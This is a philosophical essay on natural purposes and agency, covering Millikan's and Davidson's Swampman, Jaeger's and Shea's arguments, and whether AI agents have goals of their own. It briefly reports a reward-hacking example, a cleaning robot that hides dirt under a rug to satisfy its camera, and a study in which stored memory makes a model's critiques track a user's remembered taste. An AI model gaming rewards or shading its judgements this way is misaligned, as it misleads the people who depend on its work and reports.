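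The ancestors of these bacteria found the mud by following the magnetic field, so both functions contributed to their survival. Neither is a side effect, as the sound of the heart is. Frogs raise the same problem. They snap at small, dark, moving things, and this behaviour persisted because such things were often nutritious flies.

Millikan proposes looking at the mechanisms that use a signal. Whatever the magnets respond to, the rest of the bacterium works properly only if they point towards less oxygen. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could equally say the muscles that use the frog's signal are for turning the frog towards food or for turning it towards small, dark, moving things. Millikan also appeals to the conditions under which the mechanisms historically worked, which does more to decide between these descriptions. Other philosophers accept that the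 goals of simple creatures are somewhat indefinite.

### A man made by lightning

In a 1987 thought experiment, Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical copy of himself that lacked his history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body nearby and, by coincidence, turns the tree into the copy. This "Swampman" goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson thought the copy could not recognise anyone or mean anything by its words.

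Millikan had reached a similar verdict in 1984, but she was mainly concerned with evolutionary history. Davidson was concerned with personal history, and argued that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them. The two kinds of history differ greatly in a newborn baby, which has met almost nobody but whose brain has a long evolutionary history.

Suppose Swampman gets thirsty on his first afternoon, walks to the kitchen and fills a glass of water. If the tap is dry, he looks in the fridge. The intentional stance works as well for predicting him as it did for Davidson, and he adapts to changes as Davidson would have. Drinking also helps to keep him alive. Yet by Millikan's account he has no beliefs or intentions. His brain has no purpose, so it can work neither correctly nor incorrectly. If agency requires purposes of this kind, he is not an agent on his first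 day.

A bacterium is a simpler test because nobody has to decide what it thinks. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that formed by accident, and he claimed that their organs would still have functions. Suppose that a single *E. coli* cell forms in the same way. It swims towards sugar, repairs its membrane and divides. On the selected-function account, its swimming has no purpose. In good conditions, *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes, so the cell could have 4,096 descendants after four hours. As mutations appear, cells that swim badly leave fewer offspring, and swimming gradually acquires the function of finding food. A late descendant could therefore have a goal that the first cell lacked, even if the two were physically identical.

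If a laboratory instead builds the bacterium atom by atom from a scan of a living one, the copy arguably inherits the living cell's selected functions. The laboratory copied its structure from a cell whose own structure results from what its ancestors did. Swampman is different because his resemblance to Davidson is only a coincidence.

### Could any experiment tell?

No test of Swampman himself could reveal that he lacks a history. He would answer questions, respond to drugs and appear in a brain scanner exactly as Davidson would have. A DNA test would wrongly identify Davidson's parents as his. An investigator could discover his origin only from other evidence, such as a film of the lightning strike.

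In ordinary cases, biologists can test claims about which functions were selected by comparing related species, or by breeding organisms for many generations in conditions where a trait helps and in conditions where it does not. The problem with basing agency on selected functions is that two systems with all the same present properties could differ in agency. The philosopher Rosa Cao notes a related tension about mental representation. Accounts based on learning or evolution make representation depend on how a system came to be, which fits poorly with how cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use the idea. For example, they can study how a rat finds its way through a maze without investigating its ancestry.

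Millikan also wonders, partly as a joke, whether Swampman is possible at all. Biologists told her that throwing the right pieces together does not produce large molecules such as haemoglobin, which need a long series of reactions in the right order. Physics might allow a dead man's decay to run in reverse, but then Swampman would run backwards too, and his food would get fresher. This is a good reason not to expect a Swampman, but it does little to defend the historical account, because an impossible case can still show what people think makes something an agent.

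### Accepting that Swampman is not an agent

Millikan accepts the result and tries to show that the dispute over it is about more than the meaning of a word. William James described campers who walked round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept its belly towards them. They went round the squirrel in the sense that they were north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not in the sense that they were in front of it, beside it and behind it. A dispute about whether they "really" went round it would be merely verbal, and a dispute about whether Swampman "really" thinks might be too.

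She answers that a science needs a group whose members resemble one another for a reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from earlier frogs and selection removes harmful changes. Humans form such a group too. Swampman resembles Davidson because the two have the same inner structure, but nothing connects him to humans in general. Human psychology, including its categories of belief and desire, therefore does not apply to him.

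This is a reason to exclude Swampman from the human species, but a weaker reason to deny that he acts. Agency is supposed to apply to creatures as different as people, octopuses and perhaps bacteria. Human psychology does not cover octopuses either, so falling outside it is not enough to rule out agency.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition behind the Swampman thought experiment by imagining a copy of his old car that forms by chance during a storm in a junkyard. The copy's fuel gauge does not respond to the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it is not failing at anything, though people are tempted to call it broken. If intuition is wrong about the car, it may also be wrong about Swampman.

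One can accept the conclusion about the car but reject the one about Swampman. Many philosophers think that conscious experience depends only on the present state of the body. If they are right, Swampman can be in pain, and it is hard to believe that he limps to a chair because his foot hurts but is not acting for any goal. Dretske held a theory of consciousness that denies Swampman any experience, which removes the conflict but makes the result even harder to accept.

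Another defence of the historical view compares agency with water. If a liquid on another planet looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition, many philosophers would say it was not water. Similarly, Swampman might merely look like something with thoughts and goals. But chemists identified water with H₂O because that structure explains how water behaves. Swampman's present structure explains his behaviour as well as Davidson's structure explained Davidson's behaviour, so the comparison seems to favour present structure over history.

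### Starting the clock with the first heartbeat

A less drastic reply is that Swampman soon acquires a history of his own. Ten minutes after the lightning, his heart is still alive because it has been pumping blood to itself and the rest of his body. It therefore meets Wright's original conditions for having the function of pumping. Justin Garson has similarly suggested loosening the notion of selection to include cases where some things last longer than others, even if none of them are copied.

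Lasting is not sufficient, because the grip of the man on the electrified pole also keeps itself going. The account must therefore add that the activity benefits the system, for example by helping to maintain it. Self-maintenance then explains much of why the system has purposes, and history adds only that the maintenance has already happened. Swampman would still have no purposes at the first instant, but this matters less than it seems to, since drinking a glass of water takes longer than an instant.

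The reply explains the function of Swampman's heart better than it explains what his thoughts are about. If he sets out to find Davidson's wife, the fact that his heart has been beating for ten minutes does not determine whom he is looking for.

### Treating history as evidence

One could instead say that history is excellent evidence of agency but not part of what agency is. In practice, nothing as intricate as an eye appears without selection or design, so people who see an eye rightly infer that it has such a history. The inference fails only in the imaginary case of Swampman, who on this view is still an agent.

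Anyone who takes this view needs another way to say when something has gone wrong. Boorse treats abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning, but then a disease that affected nearly everyone would count as normal. *What really lives in the swamp* also mentions forward-looking functions, which do not depend on past selection, so Swampman poses no problem for them.

Millikan's best argument against these alternatives concerns what a system's goals are about. Suppose that Swampman sees Davidson's sister-in-law in the garden, takes her for his wife, and never finds out. This is a mistake only if some fact makes the wife, and not her sister, the person he has in mind. It isn't enough that he would identify her correctly in most situations, because somebody must decide which situations count. She might wear a disguise, or he might meet a lookalike from Australia. Such cases could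 be excluded as abnormal if Swampman had a past that determined what is normal for him. Davidson has such a past, because he learned to recognise one particular woman.

Swampman's thirst does not raise this difficulty, because any water would satisfy it. History may therefore matter more for goals about particular people and things than for having goals at all.

### Where history and present organisation disagree

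The main rivals to selected-function accounts derive a system's purposes from its present self-maintenance. The two approaches agree about most organisms, since selection has generally favoured bodies that maintain themselves, but disagree about a few cases.

| Case | If purposes come from past selection | If purposes come from present self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Swampman on his first day | He has no purposes of his own | He acts for his own purposes |
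| Bacterium formed by chance | Its swimming has no purpose | It swims to stay alive |
| Mutation that lets a cell digest a new food, on first use | A lucky side effect | Already has a function |
| Bacterium whose motor has never worked | The motor should turn, and fails to | The motor contributes nothing, so a failure is hard to identify |
| Salmon that dies after spawning | Its journey succeeds | Its journey has no clear purpose |
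| Chess program whose makers kept only versions that won | Winning has a selected function | It has no purposes of its own |

Judging by history gives more natural results for the motor and the salmon. Judging by present organisation works better for Swampman and for the useful mutation, where the new food keeps the cell alive from the start. Requiring both criteria would again exclude Swampman on his first day, while requiring only one or the other would include both Swampman and the chess program.

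### Whose purposes does an AI system serve?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, summarises his November paper in *Mind & Language*. He thinks that biological agents and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that only organisms have purposes of their own, whereas current AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside. On this view, a chess program really does have the purpose of winning, but that purpose comes from the people who made it.

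Shea denies that this is prejudice in favour of biology. He holds that an agent need not be an organism to have its own purposes, although only living things have them at present. AI systems could develop in that direction, and he sees "tiny hints of that already". He also thinks people have a choice, because they could build ever more powerful AI tools and leave living things as the only source of purpose. He considers the difference between such tools and systems with their own purposes important for the ethics and welfare of AI and for planning a society full of it.

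Shea leaves the full explanation of an agent's own purposes to the paper itself. In the summary, he writes only that purposes arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and that current AI lacks whatever produces them. He does not specify there whether purposes come from history, present organisation or both, or what change would reverse the verdict on AI. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, cite his earlier work for the view that biological functions can have several sources, so that work does not commit him to natural selection alone.

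If any history of selection were enough to give a system purposes, it would be hard to exclude current AI systems, because training is arguably a form of selection. If purposes came from present self-maintenance instead, an AI system would have to help keep itself in existence to have them. If both were necessary, its behaviour would also need to have persisted because it helped keep the system going.

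Shea argues that even when an AI system starts pursuing a goal nobody intended, the goal is not the system's own. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt, and it learns to push the dirt under a rug. The engineers did not want this, but on Shea's account hiding dirt is still not the robot's own purpose. This is plausible, since the engineers' mistake alone does not make the goal the robot's own, just as a badly wired thermostat that overheats a room does not want the room hot.

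The case makes "imposed from outside" harder to interpret, since nobody chose the goal of hiding dirt. If the training imposed that goal, then natural selection might equally have imposed the bacterium's goals. A defender could answer that selection favoured the bacterium's behaviour because it helped bacteria survive and reproduce, while the robot's training rewarded behaviour for its effect on a camera image. That would distinguish the two by who or what benefits, without requiring the robot to be made of cells.

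Shea argues separately that agents need some unity among their goals. In a post about *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, he describes wanting to eat everything at a buffet and also wanting his friends' respect. Someone who prioritised food one minute and respect the next would keep undoing what he had achieved. Dennett's intentional stance already assumes that an agent's goals fit together reasonably well, because otherwise attributing goals to it would predict little of its behaviour. Shea thinks that accounts based on a system's inner workings should explicitly require this unity, which he treats as a matter of degree.

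Shea expects conflicts between a system's goals to become a greater threat as the system gets better at choosing and controlling its behaviour, so it needs better ways of balancing those goals. Engineers could design or train these into AI systems, which would give the systems what the abstract of the same paper calls "a deeper kind of goal-directedness or agency". Balancing goals well would not by itself give a system purposes of its own. A robot could sensibly balance cleaning, charging and staying out of people's way even if its owner had chosen all three goals.

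## Whether matter must be settled before algorithms

Shea applies one account of purposes to organisms and AI systems alike. Such a comparison is only as good as its account of organisms, and biologists disagree about whether bacteria and plants have agency at all. It may therefore seem sensible to find out which physical systems are agents before judging computer programs. The argument for doing so might run as follows:

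1. Every running algorithm is a physical process, such as the switching of transistors on a chip.
2. Scientists have no agreed criterion for sorting physical systems into agents and everything else.
3. Without one, people judge algorithms by their behaviour, and AI systems learn much of their behaviour from agents, namely the people who wrote their training data.
4. So scientists should settle which physical systems are agents before they judge algorithms.

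This argument is a reconstruction. Cronin and Walker connect agency with causal history, and Jaeger contrasts organisms with algorithms, but none of them appears to have proposed settling the question of agency in matter before addressing it in algorithms.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because other physical systems might be no easier to judge than algorithms. The argument also needs the premise that some of them, such as living cells, provide clearer evidence. This premise has some merit, because a bacterium does not learn to look for food from descriptions of other bacteria doing so. A language model, however, has learned from countless descriptions of people pursuing goals, so it can produce the sentence "I want to finish this" whether or not it wants anything.

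### Control and autonomy

The closest published statement is *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?* by the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), which relies on the neurobiologist Francisco Varela's distinction between two "logics". Under the logic of control, a scientist studies a thing from outside, as an engineer would, and asks what it consists of and how its parts interact. The logic of autonomy is a view from inside, and it concerns things that have a perspective, so that there is something it is like to be them.

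Frank counts every living thing as an autonomous agent that makes its own goals and creates and maintains itself. Scientists, especially physicists, are used to the logic of control, and nobody yet knows how to model autonomy. Frank thinks this is why people mistakenly call AI programs agents, even though the programs have "the wrong kind of logic". He allows that somebody might one day build a machine with the right kind, but thinks nobody yet understands what that would require.

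Frank has already decided whether algorithms are agents, so he does not conclude that this question should wait until agency in matter is settled. Anyone who wanted to settle agency in matter first would have to say that nobody yet knows whether AI systems are agents.

It is also unclear how Frank can be so sure about AI if nobody understands what autonomy requires. People can sometimes tell that a thing lacks a property they cannot explain. It was obvious that stones do not digest long before anyone understood digestion. But it is not as obvious that AI systems lack autonomy, so Frank needs to identify at least one requirement that they clearly fail to meet.

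Self-maintenance is one candidate requirement for agency. An experimenter can study it from outside, for instance by disabling a pump in a cell's membrane and seeing whether the cell replaces it, so it seems to fall under Frank's logic of control. Having a perspective falls under his logic of autonomy, but nobody knows how to check whether a bacterium has one, and Frank counts bacteria as agents. Scientists can therefore test for self-maintenance, but it isn't the requirement that distinguishes his two logics.

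### What follows from being physical

A running algorithm is a physical process, even when someone runs it with pencil and paper, but people can judge much of what physical systems do without studying their materials. A schoolchild, an abacus and a pocket calculator can all add, and checking their sums requires no theory of neurons, beads or silicon. If agency is like adding, one functional criterion will cover both cells and chips, as Kagan and colleagues hope, and there will be no reason to start with either.

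*Interrogating artificial agency* describes how one might derive such a criterion from biology. One starts from the ways organisms maintain themselves and looks for more abstract principles behind them, which a system without a metabolism might also satisfy.

It is hard to know which features of living things an artificial agent can lack. Aircraft designers left out feathers and flapping but kept lift, and they could check their choice by seeing whether the machine flew. No comparable test would show that a program without metabolism was only an imitation of an agent. A supporter of settling matter first can therefore object that every functional criterion already rests on an assumption about which features of living matter agency requires.

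But a criterion that keeps metabolism also assumes an answer. Studying cells first would not solve the problem, because every living cell has a metabolism at some stage of its life. Comparing cells therefore cannot show whether an agent could do without one. Researchers would need to examine something that has never had a metabolism but might still be an agent, and programs are obvious candidates.

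An algorithm's physical basis matters more if agents must maintain themselves, but it can be unclear which physical system must do the maintaining. Hamon and colleagues define self-maintenance as a structure's ability to change its interactions with its surroundings so as to keep its integrity. Their Lenia patterns do this on the grid, but they do nothing to repair the chip that computes the grid. Someone who thinks the chip is the only real system will call the pattern an imitation. Others may reply that a whirlpool is real even though it, too, is only a pattern in water that it did not make.

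In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology to contest the idea, common in AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. The whole argument rests on that idea. A banknote is money because of how people treat it, and no analysis of the paper it is printed on would reveal this. If agency were similar, studying matter would never settle which things have it. This view fits an ambassador, whose power to act depends on other people, better than it fits a bacterium swimming towards sugar in an otherwise empty dish.

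### Working without an agreed criterion

In his essay for Quanta Magazine, Ball accepts that no proper theory of agency exists yet. Such a theory would have to explain how organisms determine their goals, how molecules or neurons represent those goals (if they do), and how organisms combine information about themselves and their surroundings to make a decision. It might also have to provide a way to measure agency.

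The lack of an agreed criterion is less of an obstacle than it seems. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life either, but they agree that rabbits are alive even though they argue about viruses. If researchers wait for full agreement about agency, they might never get to algorithms.

Scientists sometimes study machines first and learn about nature from them. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a sound theory of heat. Sadi Carnot's 1824 analysis of engines then helped physicists find laws that also apply to stars and living bodies.

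Work on organisms and work on AI could inform each other. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a forum post summarising a paper by Okasha, notes that the concept of agency comes up both in biology and in research on aligning AI with human aims. *Mind the Matter* (2023), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, is about which systems are agents in more than a metaphorical sense. It draws on the physics of active matter, research on very simple forms of cognition and AI modelled on living things, and argues that researchers in these fields already use notions of agency that treat it as real and do not reduce it to mechanism.

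Reasoning across the two fields can become circular. A biologist may say that a cell runs a "program" because computers do, while an engineer calls a program an "agent" because animals are agents, and each usage can seem to confirm the other. It would be safer to develop a measure on one kind of system and then check whether it gives believable results for the other. For example, a measure of anticipation devised for bacteria would be flawed if it gave its highest score to a spreadsheet.

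### Behaviour that AI systems learn from people

Macrine uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room to support the view that behaviour alone cannot establish agency. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The answers look fluent to readers outside, but the person understands none of them. Macrine holds that agency, too, depends on how a system organises and sustains its capacities over time, not just on its output. The analogy is imperfect because Searle's argument is about understanding, and the person in the room is an agent.

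The problem of copying people also applies to only some algorithms. A language model learns from human writing, but a chess program can learn by playing against itself, and the sorting programs and Lenia patterns copied nobody. Even a language model sometimes has to act without a close example to follow. If a task changes halfway through and the model finds a new way to finish it, that is better evidence of goal-directedness than any statement about what it wants, though it doesn't settle whose goal it is.

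Researchers can study an algorithm's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They can stop a program, copy it exactly, change one number in the copy and restart both. Nobody can do this with a living cell, since no two cells are exactly alike and many ways of measuring a cell disturb or kill it. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of a Lenia pattern, they knew every rule that governed what happened next. A large neural network is less transparent in practice, because researchers can read every number in it and still not know what the numbers do together.

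Despite these advantages, researchers should not develop criteria on algorithms first, because they need both living and artificial cases to calibrate them. Criteria need clear cases at both ends, much as a thermometer needs fixed points such as melting ice and boiling water. Simple programs work well at the lower end. Bubble sort, for example, showed that one measure of delayed gratification is too broad. At the upper end, people are the clearest examples, since no program is accepted by everyone as an agent.

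### Decisions that cannot wait

Chai and Railton point out that developers increasingly rely on AI systems to exercise some degree of agency, meaning a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A company that lets a program spend money has to set limits on it now, whether or not biologists eventually conclude that bacteria are agents.

This urgency does not refute the argument for taking matter first, because it is not evidence about which systems are agents. But it means people must often make decisions before anyone has settled that question. Many decisions do not depend on the answer. If a program books the wrong flight, a court can ask the same questions whether the program is an agent or an imitation: who authorised it, what its limits were and whether anybody could have stopped it.

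The question is harder to avoid if a program might have interests. Someone who must decide whether it is wrong to delete the program faces a choice similar to the one people already face about lobsters, and can only weigh how likely the program is to have interests against how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Is living matter a secure starting point?

Settling matter first makes most sense if living things are clear examples of agents. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency. They observe that butterflies can fly against a strong breeze, while the wind pushes clouds along. They define agency as an organism's overall autonomous activity, including activity inside it. For example, when a cell's membrane begins to harden, the cell adds more unsaturated fats to keep it fluid. Even at rest,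 the cells of a human body turn over an estimated 1.7 kilograms an hour of ATP, the molecule that powers much of what they do.

Defining agency as the self-generated activity of organisms automatically makes living things agents, so studying them cannot show whether anything else has agency. Not all supporters of biological agency define it this broadly. Rosslenbroich and colleagues note that the philosopher Álvaro Moreno excludes the processes that build and maintain a cell, and reserves the term for those that manage the cell's interactions with its surroundings.

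James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject the whole approach in a 2025 paper, *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*. They accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways but argue that natural selection explains why and mechanisms explain how, which leaves nothing for agency to explain.

DiFrisco and Gawne also think that claims about the goals of simple organisms and cells are untestable unless they refer to natural selection. If a stem cell fails to develop into a specialised cell and dies, we need evidence other than the outcome to say that its goal was to develop rather than to die. They see no need to say that *E. coli* makes a decision when it switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose. The cell has more than one stable state and moves between them as conditions change, as heated liquids do. They object to the claim that bacteria have a little of the agency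 that people have, because nobody explains the evolution of flight by saying that the wingless ancestors of birds flew to a lesser degree.

DiFrisco and Gawne raise a further objection to Potter and Mitchell's claim that whole organisms cause things. They argue that no experiment could show that the whole, and not some part, was the cause, because nobody can alter a whole organism without altering its parts. This seems too strong. A researcher could replace some parts while keeping their arrangement, then keep the parts and change the arrangement. If only the second change affected the organism's behaviour, the arrangement would be what mattered. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this result but would call the arrangement one more mechanism.

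Erik Svensson, an evolutionary biologist, accepts that agency and natural purpose can be useful metaphors. But he argues that what people perceive as agency is only a product of past selection, and that using the concept may encourage biologists to see adaptations everywhere. In a later post, *Agency in evolutionary biology* (2026), he calls the concept redundant and criticises Ball for treating agency as something that evolutionary theory could not explain even in principle. He also points out that the John Templeton Foundation, which also funds Frank's project, has paid for much of the recent work. This funding may help explain why the concept has become popular, but it does not show that the concept is mistaken.

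### What the concept of agency might add

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball takes nearly the opposite view to the one Svensson attributes to him. He thinks evolution gave organisms agency and ordinary mechanisms produce it. In his view, DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken a phenomenon for a rival explanation. Photosynthesis consists of molecular reactions, but it is still useful to name the whole process and ask how it works.

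Natural selection explains why animals can see, but an account of vision also needs optics and neuroscience. Foxes have evolved to chase hares, but this does not predict whether a fox with cubs to look after will chase one, or which way the hare will turn. Ball wants a theory of how organisms set priorities and resolve conflicts between goals. He thinks it could also help show what AI systems would need in order to have genuine agency.

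The comparison with photosynthesis is partly fair, but organisms that photosynthesise share much of the chemistry behind the process. It is not yet clear that foxes and bacteria share mechanisms that would make agency one phenomenon. Okasha has similar doubts. He told Quanta Magazine that scientists have always known that organisms respond flexibly, so a new word for this adds little.

The biologist Sonia Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood her work in criticising it. She says her notion of agency concerns the physical results of natural processes and involves no conscious desire. In 2022, Sultan and two colleagues defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. DiFrisco and Gawne find it hard to see how an organism could fail to take part in its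 own development. But the definition also requires self-regulation, which some systems lack. A cup of tea, for example, cools without regulating itself. The definition's weakness is that biologists studied regulation long before anyone proposed calling it agency.

Ball gives an example of organisms' choices affecting their evolution. Some animals try a new plant without being genetically programmed to. If they keep eating it, selection may favour those that digest it well. Ball takes this to show that evolutionary biology already includes agency. A critic could conclude the opposite, since biologists already call this process "behavioural drive" and can study it without a general concept of agency.

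Mitchell makes a stronger claim than Sultan. Since he counts whole organisms as causes, he would say that you, not your atoms or genes, made your coffee. But he agrees that the concept of agency must prove useful to science, and he and Potter think it first needs a proper naturalistic theory. Potter suggests looking for measurable indicators of different dimensions of agency.

These answers are a partial concession that the research programme does not exist yet, although some of the work has begun. CASP's *Missions & Goals*, on a website about research into biological purpose, lists projects on measuring purpose in blood platelets, mistakes in birds' nest-building and material models of agency. But DiFrisco and Gawne want explanations and predictions that existing methods cannot provide, and the projects will answer them only if they produce some.

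Both sides accept that organisms are goal-directed in some sense, and disagree mainly about whether calling this agency explains anything. Bourrat and Barron take a middle position with their test for candidates. They add that the goal one attributes to an organism depends on the timescale, since a cheetah's goal could be to catch prey or to produce offspring. Their position would not settle the question for algorithms even if every biologist accepted it, because they deliberately exclude artefacts and non-living systems.

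People might be a more secure starting point, because they can report on their own mental states, as DiFrisco and Gawne require. But language models produce such reports too, and theirs are much weaker evidence.

### If all matter has agency

Some theorists would settle the question about matter immediately. Johung (2024), in *Animating*, describes new materialism, a movement in philosophy, political science and geography, as proposing that all matter has agency akin to that of living humans. According to the website Critical Posthumanism, most social theory attributes agency only to humans, while posthumanist theorists tend to emphasise the agency of other things. Colman (2018) discusses one motive for this. The new materialists Diana Coole and Samantha Frost want an alternative to a Western tradition in which humans are the agents and nature is theirs to dominate.

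Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, holds that things become distinct only through their relations. Barad calls this process "intra-action" and locates agency in it, so a lump of matter does not, strictly speaking, have agency.

If all matter literally has agency, nothing merely imitates an agent. A rock and a dead cat would both have agency. A chip would have it while running a chess program, while overheating and while switched off, so we could learn nothing about the program from the chip's agency. People who accept that all matter has agency still need a way to say that a fox is looking for a hare but a falling rock is not looking for the ground. Whatever criterion they use will serve the same purpose that "agency" did before.

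New materialists may not mind this if they mainly want to change how people think about the rest of nature. But the distinction also matters for responsibility. In *Accidental Agents*, Crowley builds on theories that distribute agency among many things, and acknowledges the political criticism of them. One obvious worry is that if a river, a dam and an engineer all have agency, it is harder to say who should answer for a flood.

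Andrew Pickering, who studies the history of science, has a weaker view that preserves more distinctions. For him, agency in its minimal sense is doing something, and the world is "lively" because everything in it does things. His example is a series of experiments, begun in the 1970s, in which physicists searched for free quarks. They floated grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field and applied an electric field from the side. A grain that moved as though it carried a third of an electron's charge would have been evidence of a free quark.

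The floating grains repeatedly surprised the physicists. Early on, they got credible results by moving two metal plates further apart, although theory suggested placing them as close together as possible. Pickering calls this exchange between people and apparatus a "dance of agency".

Pickering adds that agency in this sense is everywhere, but that only fairly stable arrangements, such as reliable instruments, are agents. An instrument can stop being an agent if it becomes unreliable. Some arrangements also have goals. On his account, a thermostat has one because it and the room affect each other in a loop.

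The homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948, could also adapt. It sent electric currents to other homeostats and responded to the currents that came back. If the currents did not settle towards zero, it changed its own circuits at random until the currents did.

| System | Does something | Has a goal, for Pickering | Searches for a new way to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
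| Quark apparatus | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Homeostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pickering thinks it is strained to deny that thermostats and homeostats have purposes of their own. This is not very convincing for the thermostat, because its feedback loop would maintain whatever temperature someone set.

The homeostat has a stronger claim to agency. If someone reversed one of its connections, it should search for another arrangement that worked. Kenton and colleagues would therefore probably count it as an agent, because they look for systems that adapt when their actions have different effects. But it does not build or repair its own parts, so it is still an imitation by the standard of self-maintenance.

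Pickering accepts that organisms, unlike these machines, organise themselves far from equilibrium, but says that whether this matters depends on why one draws the distinction. He also mentions an intermediate case: in the late 1950s and early 1960s, Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask experimented with metal threads that grew by electrolysis and could re-form themselves. The threads were neither living things nor programs, so a criterion developed only on cells, or only on software, might well misclassify them.

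## How AI agents fare under the criteria

An AI agent has no skin or membrane marking its boundary, so anyone applying a criterion to it must first decide what the agent includes.

### The parts of an AI agent

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to find out why its website is slow and fix it. The agent contains a language model, which turns text into more text. A surrounding program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, sends the model the shop's request and a list of tools. If the model's output includes a request for a speed test, the program runs the test, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the site is faster or the attempt fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the difference between an agent and a single prompt, and notes that self-driving cars and chess engines have such loops too.

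| Part | Role in the example | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Billions of numbers that determine the model's output | Normally unchanged |
| Working context | The request, the test results and the steps so far | Usually gone |
| Stored memory | A note on how the shop's database works | Available for later tasks |
| Tools | A speed test, a code editor, a web browser | Still available |
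| Surrounding program | Passes text and results back and forth | Idle until something starts it again |

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the lasting part of such a system as

A = (θ, Σ), where Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of instructions p, memory m, tools T and control logic g. The working context is part of a temporary state X. The system's next action depends on θ, Σ and X, but Ren and colleagues do not count X as part of the agent's make-up because it seldom outlasts the task.

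By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so one can no longer deny them agency on the ground that they lose track of a goal after a few steps. Software is a favourable case, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, because a computer can check the results and errors show up quickly. But competence alone cannot establish agency, since chess programs have played well for years without settling whether they are agents.

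### Which part would be the agent?

A model's weights are unlikely to be the agent, because a file on a disk does nothing. The same weights can also serve thousands of users at once, so if they were the agent, a single agent might be repairing one user's website while planning another's wedding, with no connection between the two. A single run of the program is a better candidate, because it has one task and responds to what happens. It would be a short-lived agent, though, since most of its state disappears when the task ends.

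If the stored memory counts as part of the system, the system lasts longer and its past affects it. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument. Without stored memory, it asserted no flaw in ten attempts and praised the argument for rejecting a false choice. When given a note left over from a conversation with a user who had wanted brutal criticism, it asserted a flaw all ten times and called the same part of the argument a straw man.

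When an agent saves a note, the combination of model and memory changes, but the model's weights do not. Engineers can replace the model with a newer one and keep the notes, or give the same notes to a hundred runs at once. Ordinary ideas about what makes someone the same individual do not settle how many agents there would be in either case.

Different criteria favour different parts of an AI agent. An account based on causal history favours the weights, because training shaped them. An account based on learning from experience favours the memory, because its notes record what happened in use. A test of getting around obstacles favours the run, because that is the part that does so. Finding a different part to pass each test does not show that any single thing passes them all.

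### Jaeger's three differences

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger argues that nothing purely algorithmic is an agent, whatever its parts. Jaeger would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm". The argument is based on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

Organisms make themselves, in that a cell's parts produce one another (its organisational closure). The cell's most basic goal, staying alive, comes from this activity. People, by contrast, supply an algorithm's objective, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger holds that this is true even of language models, though their makers specify the objective only very generally, such as completing phrases.

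Organisms are also embodied in a way that computers are not. Engineers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the "software" helps to make its own "hardware", because genes specify the enzymes that copy and read them. These enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, which depends on the chemistry of the whole cell and isn't written in the genes.

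The remaining difference is between large and small worlds, a distinction Jaeger takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Organisms face a large world, in which information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so they must work out what the problem is before solving it. Algorithms exist in a small world, where every possible problem has a defined starting point, target and set of steps to search.

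The difference in self-making is the hardest to dispute. An AI agent does not build or repair its chips, and its owner can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. It is less clear why the separation of software from hardware should matter in itself. Jaeger argues that it matters because an algorithm affects the world only through users, or through sensors and motors that somebody else provides. But a person with a cochlear implant also hears through a device that somebody else provided, and this does not make them less of an agent.

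Current AI agents count against the claim about small worlds. Jaeger concluded in 2023 that algorithms cannot compete with people at ill-defined problems or at tasks that call for common sense. "The website is slow" is an ill-defined problem by any ordinary standard, and current agents often solve problems like it. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), these agents are new in that they work out courses of action in settings that nobody had fully modelled for the task. Jaeger could reply that the problem is still well defined for the agent because it arrives as text in a format that people fixed, but then anything a person can type would belong to a small world, and the distinction would no longer tell us much about what algorithms can do.

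### Is agency beyond computation?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further and argue that agency is not computational at all. "Relevance realization" is their term for working out what matters in a situation. A paramecium (a single-celled organism) and a porpoise both live in water. At the paramecium's tiny scale water is like syrup, and it has to drill its way through, while the porpoise has to deal with the way water flows around its body. Together with a point from Jaeger's earlier paper about searching, the argument runs roughly as follows:

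1. An organism's surroundings have indefinitely many features, and no list says which of them matter.
2. An algorithm can search only among possibilities that somebody has already defined.
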